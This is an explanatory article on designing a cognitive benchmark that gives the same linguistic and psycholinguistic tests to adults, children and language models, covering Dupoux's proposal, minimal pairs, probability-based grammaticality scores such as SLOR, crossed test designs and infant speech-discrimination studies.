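# Building a cognitive benchmark for language from linguistic and psycholinguistic tests

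## The proposal: one set of language tests for adults, children and machines

A cognitive benchmark for language is a set of tests that researchers can give to both people and computer systems to compare what each has learned of a language. The tests come from linguistics and from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people learn, understand and produce language. Most are very simple. In the visual vocabulary task, for example, a participant hears a word such as "swordfish", sees four pictures and picks the one that goes with the word. The three wrong pictures range from things much like a swordfish to things nothing like it.

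*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare adults, children aged 3 to 12 and nine vision-language models, which are systems that take images as well as text. The adults and children both heard a word and chose a picture. For the models, the researchers took each model's score for how well the word matched each picture and converted the four scores into proportions. They could then compare those proportions with the share of five-year-olds, or of adults, who picked each picture. The comparison includes mistakes as well as correct answers, since a model can give the swordfish the top score and still rank the wrong pictures quite differently from the way children do.

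Emmanuel Dupoux's *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2018) proposes combining many such tests into one benchmark that covers every level of language. Dupoux is a cognitive scientist in Paris who studies how infants learn to speak.

### The levels of language

Phonetics concerns the physical sounds of a language, or the gestures of a signed language, and how people make them. For example, speakers use the tongue and larynx differently for the *k* and the *z* of "cookies". Phonology concerns how a language organizes its sounds, including which differences distinguish words, as the first consonant distinguishes "light" from "right". Morphology concerns the meaningful parts of words, such as the final *z* sound that makes "cookie" plural.

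Syntax governs how words combine into sentences. "The dog eats the cat" is an English sentence, but "the eats dog the cat" is not. Semantics is the meaning that words and their arrangement together produce, so "the brown horse chases the white dog" does not fit a picture of a brown dog chasing a white horse. Pragmatics covers what an utterance conveys on a particular occasion. "I have some news" may announce good or bad news, and the listener works out which from the context.

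eCampusOntario's *Human Language and Language Science*, the source of the cookie and news examples, explains that most of this knowledge is implicit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. Adults can therefore tell researchers little about the rules of English, and two-year-olds can tell them nothing, so researchers present a stimulus and record a response instead.

### What a language model computes

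Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their worked example assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77 as the word after it. The probability of continuing with "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, carried through from the first word to the last, gives the probability of a whole sentence:

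$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1)\, P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

This is the string probability. It shrinks with almost every added word, so researchers usually report its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They often divide that sum by the number of words before comparing sentences of different lengths.

In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's probabilities come from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers in large models) to improve its predictions of a very large body of text. A chatbot uses the same computation to produce a likely next token, add it to the text and repeat. It answers questions largely because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

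An experimenter can therefore test a language model either by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence or by typing in a question and reading the reply. Neither the probability nor the reply is in itself a judgement that a sentence is grammatical, true or natural. A sentence about swordfish may be all three and still have a low probability because few people write about swordfish.

### A benchmark for explaining infants

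Dupoux wanted to "reverse engineer" the infant by building a system that learns a language as a baby does, from the kind of input a baby really gets. He hoped the system would help with two puzzles.

One is the bootstrapping problem. Children seem to need each level of language to learn the others. A child apparently needs pairs of words such as "light" and "right" to discover that English distinguishes *l* from *r*, but apparently needs the sounds to recognise those words. Infants solve this problem with little or no correction, since much of the learning happens before they can talk.

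The other puzzle is the course that learning takes. Infants start learning words before they have finished learning sounds. They begin to tell native from foreign vowels and consonants at about six months and are still refining those categories well after their first birthday. By that birthday, they have also learned which sequences of sounds their language allows and what a number of common words mean. The timetable also varies surprisingly little, given that the amount of speech children hear can differ more than tenfold between families and cultures. If the onset of babbling varied as much, some children would start at six months and others at five years, but the observed range is six to ten months.

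A benchmark for this purpose has to measure what a learner knows at every level of language, then measure it again later. It does not have to rank products. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes ordinary benchmarks, which help engineers compare and improve systems, from experiments that aim to explain how a system behaves.

A high score would be weak evidence about how infants learn language, because machines learn from so much more of it. By Dupoux's estimate, adults address between 8 and 44 million words to a child by the age of four. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Jurafsky and Martin cite, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times the upper estimate for a child. A system that reached a child's level after a similar amount of exposure would be informative. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) frame the test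 this way in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, asking how many hours of exposure a machine needs before its command of a language is comparable to a child's.

### Cognitive indistinguishability

Psychologists had already proposed many criteria for a successful model of language learning. Dupoux counted nine from Brian MacWhinney in 1978, nine from Robert Berwick in 1985, six from Steven Pinker in 1987, three from Charles Yang in 2002 and two from Michael Frank and colleagues in 2010. The lists mix demands on the input, the end product, the course of learning and the plausibility of the mechanism. Dupoux thought some of these demands were partly a matter of taste, since a researcher may like a model because it seems plausible or because it uses neurons.

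Formal learning theorists have a sharper standard, learnability in the limit, which goes back to work by E. Mark Gold in 1967. A learner succeeds if its grammar becomes equivalent to the target grammar after some finite time. But the definition sets no upper limit on that time, which could be a million years, and it includes no method for checking equivalence. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two context-free grammars, a standard class in formal linguistics, generate the same sentences, and it is often unclear what grammar a neural network has learned. Engineers score a system against answers from human adults, which is a fair way to test the end state but of little use for tracking a learner's progress towards it.

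Dupoux replaced all of these with one operational rule. A human and a machine are *cognitively indistinguishable* on a set of cognitive tests if their results overlap numerically. The machine has to behave as people do, but it need not contain the components that linguists describe or look plausible to anybody.

Dupoux did not say how much overlap is enough, but *DevBench* suggests one workable standard. Tan and colleagues randomly split their human participants into two halves and measured how far the halves' choices diverged. On the vocabulary task the divergence was 0.091, where 0 would mean identical patterns of choice. The closest model diverged from people by 0.179, and an untrained network by 0.740. The closest model had therefore learned a good deal but was still distinguishable from people. This standard is harder to apply to infants because, as *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*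 (2021) points out, researchers compare how long infants as a group look at expected and unexpected events, and no looking time counts as 100%.

The larger difficulty is that the rule depends on the set of tests. As Dupoux admitted, this moves the problem from choosing a criterion to choosing the tests. He left open whether they should include reaction times, brain responses, or abilities at the edge of language such as detecting an accent. He expected researchers who disagree about the essential properties of language to disagree about which tests to include as well.

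The choice of tests can reverse the conclusion about a model. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, uses the model mGPT to calculate each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprisal predicts how adults read but adds almost nothing to an explanation of when children learn nouns. A benchmark that tested only adult reading would have made mGPT look like a good stand-in for people of any age. Other tests do not distinguish between models. Every model got the same score on *DevBench*'s word-association task, including the untrained network, so *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a later study that reuses the *DevBench* tasks, leaves that one out.

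### Three conditions on a test

To guide the choice, Dupoux asked that every test be valid, reliable and administrable.

A valid test measures only what researchers intend it to measure. Linguistic tests often pursue validity by comparing stimuli that differ in only one property. Dupoux's example of an invalid test is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A machine does well if people take it for a human in a typed conversation. Dupoux objected that "thinking" is a notion from everyday psychology that is too vague to measure, and that people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, played a psychotherapist by applying simple substitution rules to what users typed, and people confided in it.

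Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, have since run the game under controlled conditions. Interrogators talked with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1 with the same instructions 56% of the time, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%. ELIZA's score slightly weakens Dupoux's second objection, since most interrogators who could compare it with a real person were not fooled. The other results support him. ELIZA, a 1960s program of substitution rules, did as well as GPT-4o, which has a far better command of English, so the game is a poor measure of linguistic knowledge. GPT-4.5 also fails the overlap rule, because interrogators chose it more often than the person. If the two were indistinguishable, they would choose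 each about half the time.

A test can also be valid for people and invalid for machines. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call this issue construct equivalence, which is whether the property a test measures in humans means the same thing in a model. Dupoux's conditions do not guarantee that it does, so anyone building a benchmark for both has to justify the equivalence for each test.

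A reliable test gives the same result when someone repeats it. Dupoux suggested estimating reliability in people from the agreement between participants or between a test and its retest, and in machines by varying the initial parameters. One *DevBench* task, which uses the looking times of 73 infants aged 4 to 14 months to infer which pictures they treat as similar, had low reliability. Two random halves of the infants agreed with each other at only 0.251, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The untrained network agreed with the infants at 0.246, better than any trained model. Splitting so small a sample lowers the first figure somewhat, but the task cannot reveal much about what a model has learned if an untrained network matches infants about as well as other infants do.

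Machine scores have their own sources of unreliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes running the same prompt twice (test-retest reliability) from asking the same question in different words (parallel-forms reliability). Parallel-forms reliability can be very poor. When Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts for a picture-vocabulary task in *LEVANTE-bench*, the accuracy of Qwen 0.8B, a small vision-language model, ranged from 48% with the worst prompt to 84% with the best. It is not obvious which of those scores should be compared with the children's.

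Dupoux adds administrability to the usual two conditions, meaning that the same test must work for adults, children and computers. Infants cannot follow instructions as adults can, so experimenters rely on what infants do spontaneously, such as looking longer at something new. Pupillometry, which measures pupil size, fails the condition for machines because it presupposes a body, as Hagendorff and colleagues note. The imitation game fails it for infants because they cannot type. Dupoux also warns that, for all three groups, nothing in the instructions, apparatus or software may give away the desired response.

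### Six tasks and the task interface

Dupoux then gave six examples of tasks the benchmark could include. The ages are those of the children in the studies he drew on.

| Task and level of language | Adult | Child | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness (phonetics to syntax) | Does this utterance sound good? | Preferential looking at 9 months; judging whether sentences are acceptable at 2 years | Probability of the utterance, or the error in reconstructing it |
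| Same-different (phonetics, phonology, semantics) | Is X the same sound, word or meaning as Y? | Renewed attention when a repeated sound changes, in newborns and at 4 months; response to an odd sound in a series at 3 months | Discrimination of sounds from the model's representations; similarity between the representations of two words |
| Part-whole (phonology, morphology) | Is word X part of sentence S? | Word spotting at 8 months | Search for a spoken word in recordings |
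| Reference (semantics, pragmatics) | Does word X refer to meaning M? | Matching words with pictures at 11 months; looking at the scene that fits the speech at 16 months | Captioning of pictures or video; Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) |
| Truth or entailment (semantics) | Is sentence S true in context C? | Truth-judgement task at 3 years | Answering questions about an image |
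| Felicity (pragmatics) | Would people say S to mean M in context C? | Giving a speaker one of three rewards, or judging which utterance is apt, at 5 years | ? |

The question mark is Dupoux's. He could point to procedures that engineers already used for the other five tasks, but he had none for felicity. A sentence can be well formed and true and still be an odd thing to say, so neither its probability nor a check against the facts can show whether it is felicitous.

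Some of the other machine entries are only loosely equivalent to the human tests. For example, a system has to produce language to caption a picture, while a 16-month-old only has to glance at the right scene.

Dupoux sorted most such tests into two kinds. In a goodness judgement, the participant says whether a single stimulus (a string of sounds, a sentence, a piece of discourse) is acceptable or weird, as in the well-formedness and felicity tasks. In a matching judgement, the participant says whether two things correspond, as in the same-different and reference tasks. The truth task is also a matching judgement if one thinks of truth as a match between an utterance and a situation.

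The two kinds of judgement require different measurements from a machine. For a matching judgement, the experimenter presents two stimuli and computes how similar the machine's internal representations of them are (each is a long list of numbers). For a goodness judgement, the experimenter presents one stimulus and needs a system that assigns it a score, such as a probability or a prediction error. A language model gives such a score for any string of words, although Dupoux thought goodness was the trickier of the two judgements.

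A task interface, in Dupoux's term, is whatever turns a model's internal states into an answer. Language models are trained to predict text, not to take psycholinguistic tests, so the experimenter has to supply the interface. The same test allows more than one. *DevBench* computed a match between the word and each picture. *LEVANTE-bench* labelled the options with capital letters, typed in a question and used a program to find the chosen letter in the reply. A model may therefore do badly because it lacks the knowledge being tested or because of the interface.

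These two projects carry out part of the proposal. *LEVANTE-bench* compares models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, on tasks whose reliability and validity psychologists have examined in children. But only two of its six tasks, vocabulary and sentence understanding, test language as such, and both ask the child to match words with pictures. None of the seven tasks in *DevBench* is a goodness judgement.

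### What the benchmark leaves out

Dupoux confined the benchmark to what a learner knows. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it and from the physical machinery that runs it, and the benchmark addresses only the first. A neural network and an idealised statistical reasoner would both count as indistinguishable from a child if they had acquired the same information about the language as the child, however little they resembled a child's mind or brain.

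He did not demand biological plausibility because it is hard to judge. Nobody knows the computing power of a brain, and a procedure that looks far too demanding may have a version that needs little computation. Some methods for finding words in speech need infinitely many steps in theory, yet work reasonably well when stopped early. The benchmark could include tests of brain activity once good ones exist.

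Because of this restriction, a score describes what the learner knows, not how it learned it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares results on BLiMP and Zorro, two collections of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models of similar design score about the same whether or not their training text resembles what children hear, so success on such a test is weak evidence that a model learns as infants do. Dupoux's remedy is to test at many points during learning. One way to do this, described in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), is to pool the published infant studies of one ability into a single curve over age, then test a model in simulations of the same experiments after increasing amounts of speech, which stand in for age.

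The benchmark's six tasks also all test how participants respond to language, not what they say. This follows from a deliberate simplification by Dupoux, in which the child listens, the input contains enough information to learn from, and parents do not adjust their speech to the child's replies. He defended it as a worst case, and as not so far from life in communities where adults speak little to infants. Testing production would require other measures, such as the length and complexity of participants' sentences, or human ratings of them.

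*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) provides two such benchmarks, which need only a sample of language produced by a child or a model. Children learning English have a command of determiners, words such as "a" and "the", by age two or three. Language models trained on a child-sized body of text do not yet show this command, and only some of those trained on far more text do.

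## Minimal pairs: the logic of changing one thing

Dupoux's example of a test that changes only one property is the pair "the dog eats the cat" and "the eats dog the cat", which contain the same five words. Psycholinguists try to hold everything else constant because many things affect how people respond to a sentence. If a speaker gives a low rating to a long sentence that describes an unlikely event and contains a doubtful verb form, the cause could be the length, the event or the verb form. If the same sentence with a different verb form gets a higher rating, the verb form is the likely reason.

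The dog pair controls length, vocabulary and word frequency perfectly, but it hardly controls word sequences. Swapping two words changes three of the four pairs of neighbouring words. "The dog", "dog eats" and "eats the" become "the eats", "eats dog" and "dog the", while "the cat" stays the same. The new sequences are all very rare in English, so a program that had only counted which words follow which would pick the right string without anything resembling a rule about subjects and verbs. The pair can show that a learner is sensitive to word order, but not what that sensitivity consists of.

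A tighter pair changes one word and arranges the rest so that the neighbouring words do not reveal the answer. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) cites the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", paired with the same sentence using "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet", so a program that relied on neighbouring words would tend to wrongly choose "is".

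### Messages and mistakes

With a language model, the researcher compares the probabilities of the two strings. Neither probability is a judgement of grammaticality, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal argument that comparing them can reveal something about grammar.

They treat every string in a body of text as the product of two steps. A writer has a message *m* to express, then puts it into words, either following the grammar (*g* = 1) or making an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

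$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\, g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here *P(m)* is how likely people are to express that message, *P(g | m)* is how likely they are to make an error, or avoid one, in expressing it, and *P(s | m, g)* is how likely the result is to be this string. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free expression of some message. An ungrammatical string still has some probability because people make mistakes.

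In a *meaning-matched pair*, one string expresses a message *m* grammatically, and the other, *s′*, is an ungrammatical string that is very probably a failed attempt to express *m*. Formally, the probability that the writer of *s′* intended *m* must exceed 1 − δ, for some small δ. A *minimal pair* is a meaning-matched pair in which *s′* is exactly one error away from the grammatical string.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Each of the other five is ungrammatical and differs from at least one of these three by a single word.

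| Ungrammatical string | Grammatical strings one change away |
|---|---|
| The moon emerge | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| A moon emerge | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge |

That makes seven minimal pairs by their count. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair, because turning the first into the second takes more than one error.

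GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". According to the theory, this is because people on Earth mention one moon far more often than several. Suppose people write about the moon emerging 1,000 times for every time they write about several moons emerging, and leave the *s* off the verb once in a hundred attempts. "The moon emerge" then appears ten times for every appearance of "The moons emerge", and a perfectly accurate model of that text would give the ungrammatical string the higher probability. The same model would give "The moon emerges", which appears 990 times, 99 times the probability of "The moon emerge".

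The example's count of pairs is also loose. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" are one of the seven pairs, so GPT-2 seems to fail on a minimal pair. But "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges", so the pair does not really share a message. Each faulty string can have only one nearly certain message, so the five faulty strings can form at most five pairs that meet the strict definition. Hu and colleagues nevertheless count all 15 combinations of a good string and a bad one as meaning-matched. Anyone writing test items should therefore check both how many words differ and whether a reader who repaired the bad sentence would arrive at the good one.

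When both sentences in a pair express the same message *m*, the log probability of the grammatical sentence is approximately log *P(m)*. The log probability of the ungrammatical sentence is approximately log *P(m)* plus the log of the error rate, plus a term that Hu and colleagues treat as constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message's probability and leaves only the effect of the error. A pair of very strange sentences can therefore be as good a test as a pair of ordinary ones, provided that both members are strange in the same way.

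### Testing the theory on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message, and that this correlation would weaken as the sentences diverged in meaning. They measured this divergence as the distance between a separate model's representations of the two sentences. Both parts of the prediction held in both languages. But the first part is easy to meet, because two sentences that share all but one word will have correlated probabilities under almost any model, including one based only on word frequency.

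The second prediction is that, if the message cancels out, the difference between a model's two log probabilities should track the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. The ratings came from earlier studies in which native speakers rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The English pairs came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. In some of the published pairs, the two sentences shared little wording. One pair, for example, consisted of a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore discarded the quarter of the pairs whose sentences differed most in wording. Among the rest, the differences in log probability correlated with the differences in rating in both languages.

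They also expected this correlation to weaken as the pairs became less alike in meaning. It did in English, but they found no clear evidence of it in Chinese. They suggest several possible reasons, including the narrower range of divergence among the Chinese pairs, a weaker model for measuring it, and differences in what Chinese and English speakers attend to when they rate sentences. The small sample may also have mattered, since dividing the 213 Chinese pairs into ten groups by divergence leaves about 20 or fewer in each, which is very few for estimating a correlation. The Chinese result is therefore only weak evidence against the theory, but this part of the theory has support from only one language.

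### Can probability sort sentences that have no partner?

The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired. This prediction is relevant to a dispute about whether minimal pairs are a fair test.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reported that the models they tested gave inaccurate and unstable judgements and tended to answer yes, whereas people are good at judging accurately and consistently. Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that models do align with human judgements if one compares the probabilities of paired sentences instead of asking the models questions. Leivada and colleagues objected that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a corrected version, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from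 people. They also argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it.

The objection matters for a benchmark meant to give people and machines the same test, because a person who rates one sentence at a time is not doing the same task as a model whose score depends on two sentences.

Hu and colleagues reply that the probability of the message can outweigh the effect of grammar. A well-calibrated model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", since Cordelia is a rare name. It may then also assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", although only the second is grammatical. A particular error that occurs in one attempt out of a hundred lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by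 4.6. Two sentences about unrelated things can easily differ by more than that for reasons other than grammar.

No cut-off in raw string probability could perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most one, so only a finite number of strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical one. A language has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that ungrammatical string. Noam Chomsky made a related point in 1957, writing that if word sequences were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. His example of a grammatical but improbable sentence was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

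Chomsky ranked sequences of equal length, so length is not the only problem. But the critics could reasonably ask for a cut-off on a better score that at least accounts for the number of words in a sentence and how common they are.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

The simplest correction for length is to divide a sentence's log probability by its number of words or tokens, giving the mean log probability. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use it in *ZhoBLiMP*, a collection of about 35,000 Chinese minimal pairs, because the sentences in some pairs differ in length. One pair contrasts the Chinese for "He is a driver" with the same sentence minus the verb, roughly "He driver". Suppose the full sentence has three words and a log probability of −18, while the faulty one has two words and a log probability of −16. The faulty sentence scores higher only because it is shorter. Dividing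 by the number of words gives −6 for the grammatical sentence and −8 for the faulty one, so the grammatical sentence now scores higher.

The mean still penalises rare words. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012, removes this penalty by first subtracting what the sentence would score if each word's probability depended only on how common the word is:

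$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \sum_i \log P(w_i)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the sentence length and *P(wᵢ)* is each word's overall frequency. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much the preceding context raises or lowers each word's probability, averaged over the words in the sentence. The invented figures below show the effect on three fully acceptable sentences.

| Sentence | Words | Log probability | Sum of log word frequencies | Mean log probability | SLOR |
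|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog slept | 3 | −15 | −21 | −5 | 2 |
| The axolotl slept | 3 | −21 | −27 | −7 | 2 |
| The dog slept on the old sofa | 7 | −28 | −42 | −4 | 2 |

Raw log probability ranks the sentence about the sofa last, and mean log probability ranks it first. SLOR scores all three sentences alike, which is closer to how people rate them, since length and rare words have little effect on human ratings.

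Real sentences are not so obliging. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, examined whether SLOR corrects by the right amount. They kept its general form but added two adjustable numbers:

$$\frac{\log P(s) - \beta \sum_i \log P(w_i) + \gamma}{n}$$

SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. They estimated the values that best matched human ratings of 1,450 English sentences, separately for models ranging from 14 million to 30 billion parameters. β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR subtracts too much for word frequency. Dividing by length also favors long sentences too much, since γ was always above 0. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, apparently because they predict rare words better from context. For the two largest models in one family, the adjusted score's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.17 higher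 than SLOR's.

These results make it risky to apply one formula to every model. A small and a large model might score differently under SLOR partly because the correction suits one better than the other. But the fitted score needs human ratings to set β and γ, and researchers then have to evaluate it on different sentences. Tjuatja and colleagues did this by repeatedly fitting on four-fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth.

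When both members of a pair contain exactly the same words, as in Dupoux's example, the scoring method doesn't matter. Length and word frequency are identical, so raw log probability, the mean and SLOR all pick the same winner. The choice matters when one member is longer or has a rarer word. In the driver example, dividing by length corrects the result but may also make the right answer too easy to get, because the grammatical sentence is longer. Published benchmarks use different methods. *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian collection by Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), scores its pairs with SLOR, while Liu and colleagues use the mean.

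None of the corrections produces the cut-off that Leivada and colleagues asked for. Hu and colleagues pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and measured how well each score separated them. They used the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

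An invented example shows how AUC can differ from accuracy on pairs. Suppose a model gives "He went to the store himself" a log probability of −20 and the version with "herself" −25. It gives "Cordelia went to the store herself" −28 and the version with "himself" −32. The model scores the grammatical sentence higher in both pairs, so its accuracy on pairs is 100%. AUC compares each grammatical sentence with each ungrammatical one, which makes four comparisons. The model gets three of them right, for an AUC of 0.75, because the grammatical sentence about Cordelia (−28) scores below "He went to the store herself" (−25).

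In the real data, no score for either model had an AUC above 0.75, meaning that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most three times in four. Mean log probability and SLOR did best. On standard minimal pairs, where the sentences are matched, the same models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The theory predicted that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap, but the results for unmatched and matched sentences are not very far apart.

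### What the reply assumes

The argument that unpaired sentences should overlap depends on several assumptions, which Hu and colleagues spell out. The first is that each message has only one grammatical wording. To make this true, they count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages, treating a preference for one wording as part of the message. The second is that errors are rare and roughly equally likely whatever the message, though they concede that this may be false of sentences with several nested clauses, which are hard to get right. They also assume that a string does not closely resemble others that express much more probable messages, and that the model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution of real text.

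Even if all this is granted, the reply shows only that a model with a good command of grammar could still produce overlapping probabilities. A model with a poor command would produce them too, so the overlap is not evidence for either side. The case for grammatical knowledge has to rest on how the model does on the pairs, and on ruling out other ways of getting them right.

The reply also does not remove the difference between models and people. Hu and colleagues consider it legitimate to test each group in a way that suits it, and remark that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. But people can judge isolated sentences, so they must be using something other than the raw probability of the string.

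*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to estimate whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log probability did when the sentences were unpaired. Their scores correlated only moderately with log probability. This suggests that models contain information about grammaticality that string probability obscures. However, a probe needs its own training, so it shows what an experimenter can extract from a model, not what the model does unaided.

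A more practical remedy is to show people the pairs too. For *BLiMP-RO*, at least 50 Romanian speakers saw the two versions of each sentence together and picked the more natural one. When one version was meant to be ungrammatical, they chose the other 96% of the time. People then do the same task as a model that chooses between two sentences, but the task no longer tests whether either can judge a sentence alone.

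### Four sentences instead of two

For some questions, no single pair can control everything that matters. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues give the example of the pseudo-cleft, a construction that puts part of a sentence into focus, as in "What he did was eat a hot meal". The focused part has to be a verb phrase ("eat a hot meal") after "did", but a noun phrase ("a hot meal") after a more specific verb such as "devoured".

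| Opening | "… was eat a hot meal" | "… was a hot meal" |
|---|---|---|
| "What he did …" | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| "What he devoured …" | Ungrammatical | Grammatical |

A researcher who used only the first column would check whether "eat a hot meal" is less surprising after "did" than after "devoured". The words being measured are the same in both sentences, but "devoured" is much rarer than "did", and a model might make worse predictions after any rare word. It would then pass without having learned the construction. In the second column, "a hot meal" has to be *less* surprising after "devoured", so a model with a general difficulty after rare words would fail. The item counts as correct only if both comparisons come out right.

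This crossed, or 2 × 2, design combines two versions of one property with two versions of another. It can also test how people and models process sentences that are all grammatical. "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is a garden-path sentence. Readers take "kicked" as the main verb, then stumble at "found" and have to reinterpret "kicked in the chaos" as a description of the child. They should stumble less if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" cannot be the main verb there, or if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked", which makes the structure explicit.

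Hu, Gauthier and colleagues measure the surprisal of "found" in all four combinations. The figures here are invented to show the calculation.

| Opening | "kicked" | "forgotten" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The child …" | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| "The child who was …" | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The two sentences in the top row differ by 5, but some of that difference may have nothing to do with the ambiguity. Forgotten children may just be more likely than kicked ones to find something. Neither sentence in the bottom row is ambiguous, so their difference of 1 estimates the part unrelated to the ambiguity. The remaining 4 is the effect of the ambiguity. A model passes the item if each change on its own makes "found" less surprising and the difference is smaller in the bottom row than in the top row.

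Hu, Gauthier and colleagues assembled 34 such test suites for English, most with 20 to 30 items and nearly all with a crossed design. They adapted 33 from earlier studies and wrote the pseudo-cleft suite themselves. They designed most of them so that a model that predicts each word from only the previous four could not beat chance. A model usually has to get several comparisons right to pass an item, so random guessing succeeds only about 25% of the time overall, compared with 50% on ordinary pairs. A score of 60% is therefore about 35 points above chance on these suites but only 10 points above chance on ordinary pairs.

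The suites also measured something other than general skill at prediction. The researchers trained several types of model on between 1 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text and calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. With the largest training set, a standard neural network of the time had a perplexity of 57, while a network trained on sentences together with their grammatical structure had a worse perplexity of 70. But the network trained with grammatical structure did better on the suites across the training sets. The type of model affected suite scores more than the amount of training text did, at least in this range.

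Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that the suites tested only 16 of the 47 phenomena listed in the chapter summaries of a standard introductory syntax textbook.

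## Sounds and words: discrimination, word recognition and word spotting

Speech, unlike print, does not come divided into words and letters. The same word sounds different from every speaker, and few words have silence on either side, so an infant has to learn which differences matter and where the words are. Tests at this level measure these basic abilities.

### Hearing a change

*Speech Perception*, an overview from Haskins Laboratories, notes that the direction of an infant's gaze is a reliable guide to what it is looking at, but that infants give no outward sign that they are listening. Researchers therefore tie the speech to something the infant can control, such as sucking. In *Speech Perception in Infants*, Eimas, Siqueland and colleagues (1971) gave infants aged one and four months a pacifier that triggered a syllable when they sucked hard enough. The infants sucked less as the syllable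 became familiar, a decline known as habituation. The syllable then changed, and if the infants started sucking more again, they had noticed the change.

The syllables differed in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the larynx starting to vibrate. English speakers hear a short delay as "ba" and a longer one as "pa". A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Categorical perception of speech sounds by infants*, compares two groups of infants. One group got used to a delay of 20 milliseconds and reacted when it rose to 40, which turns "ba" into "pa". The other group did not react to a change from 60 to 80, which is equally large but leaves the syllable a "pa".

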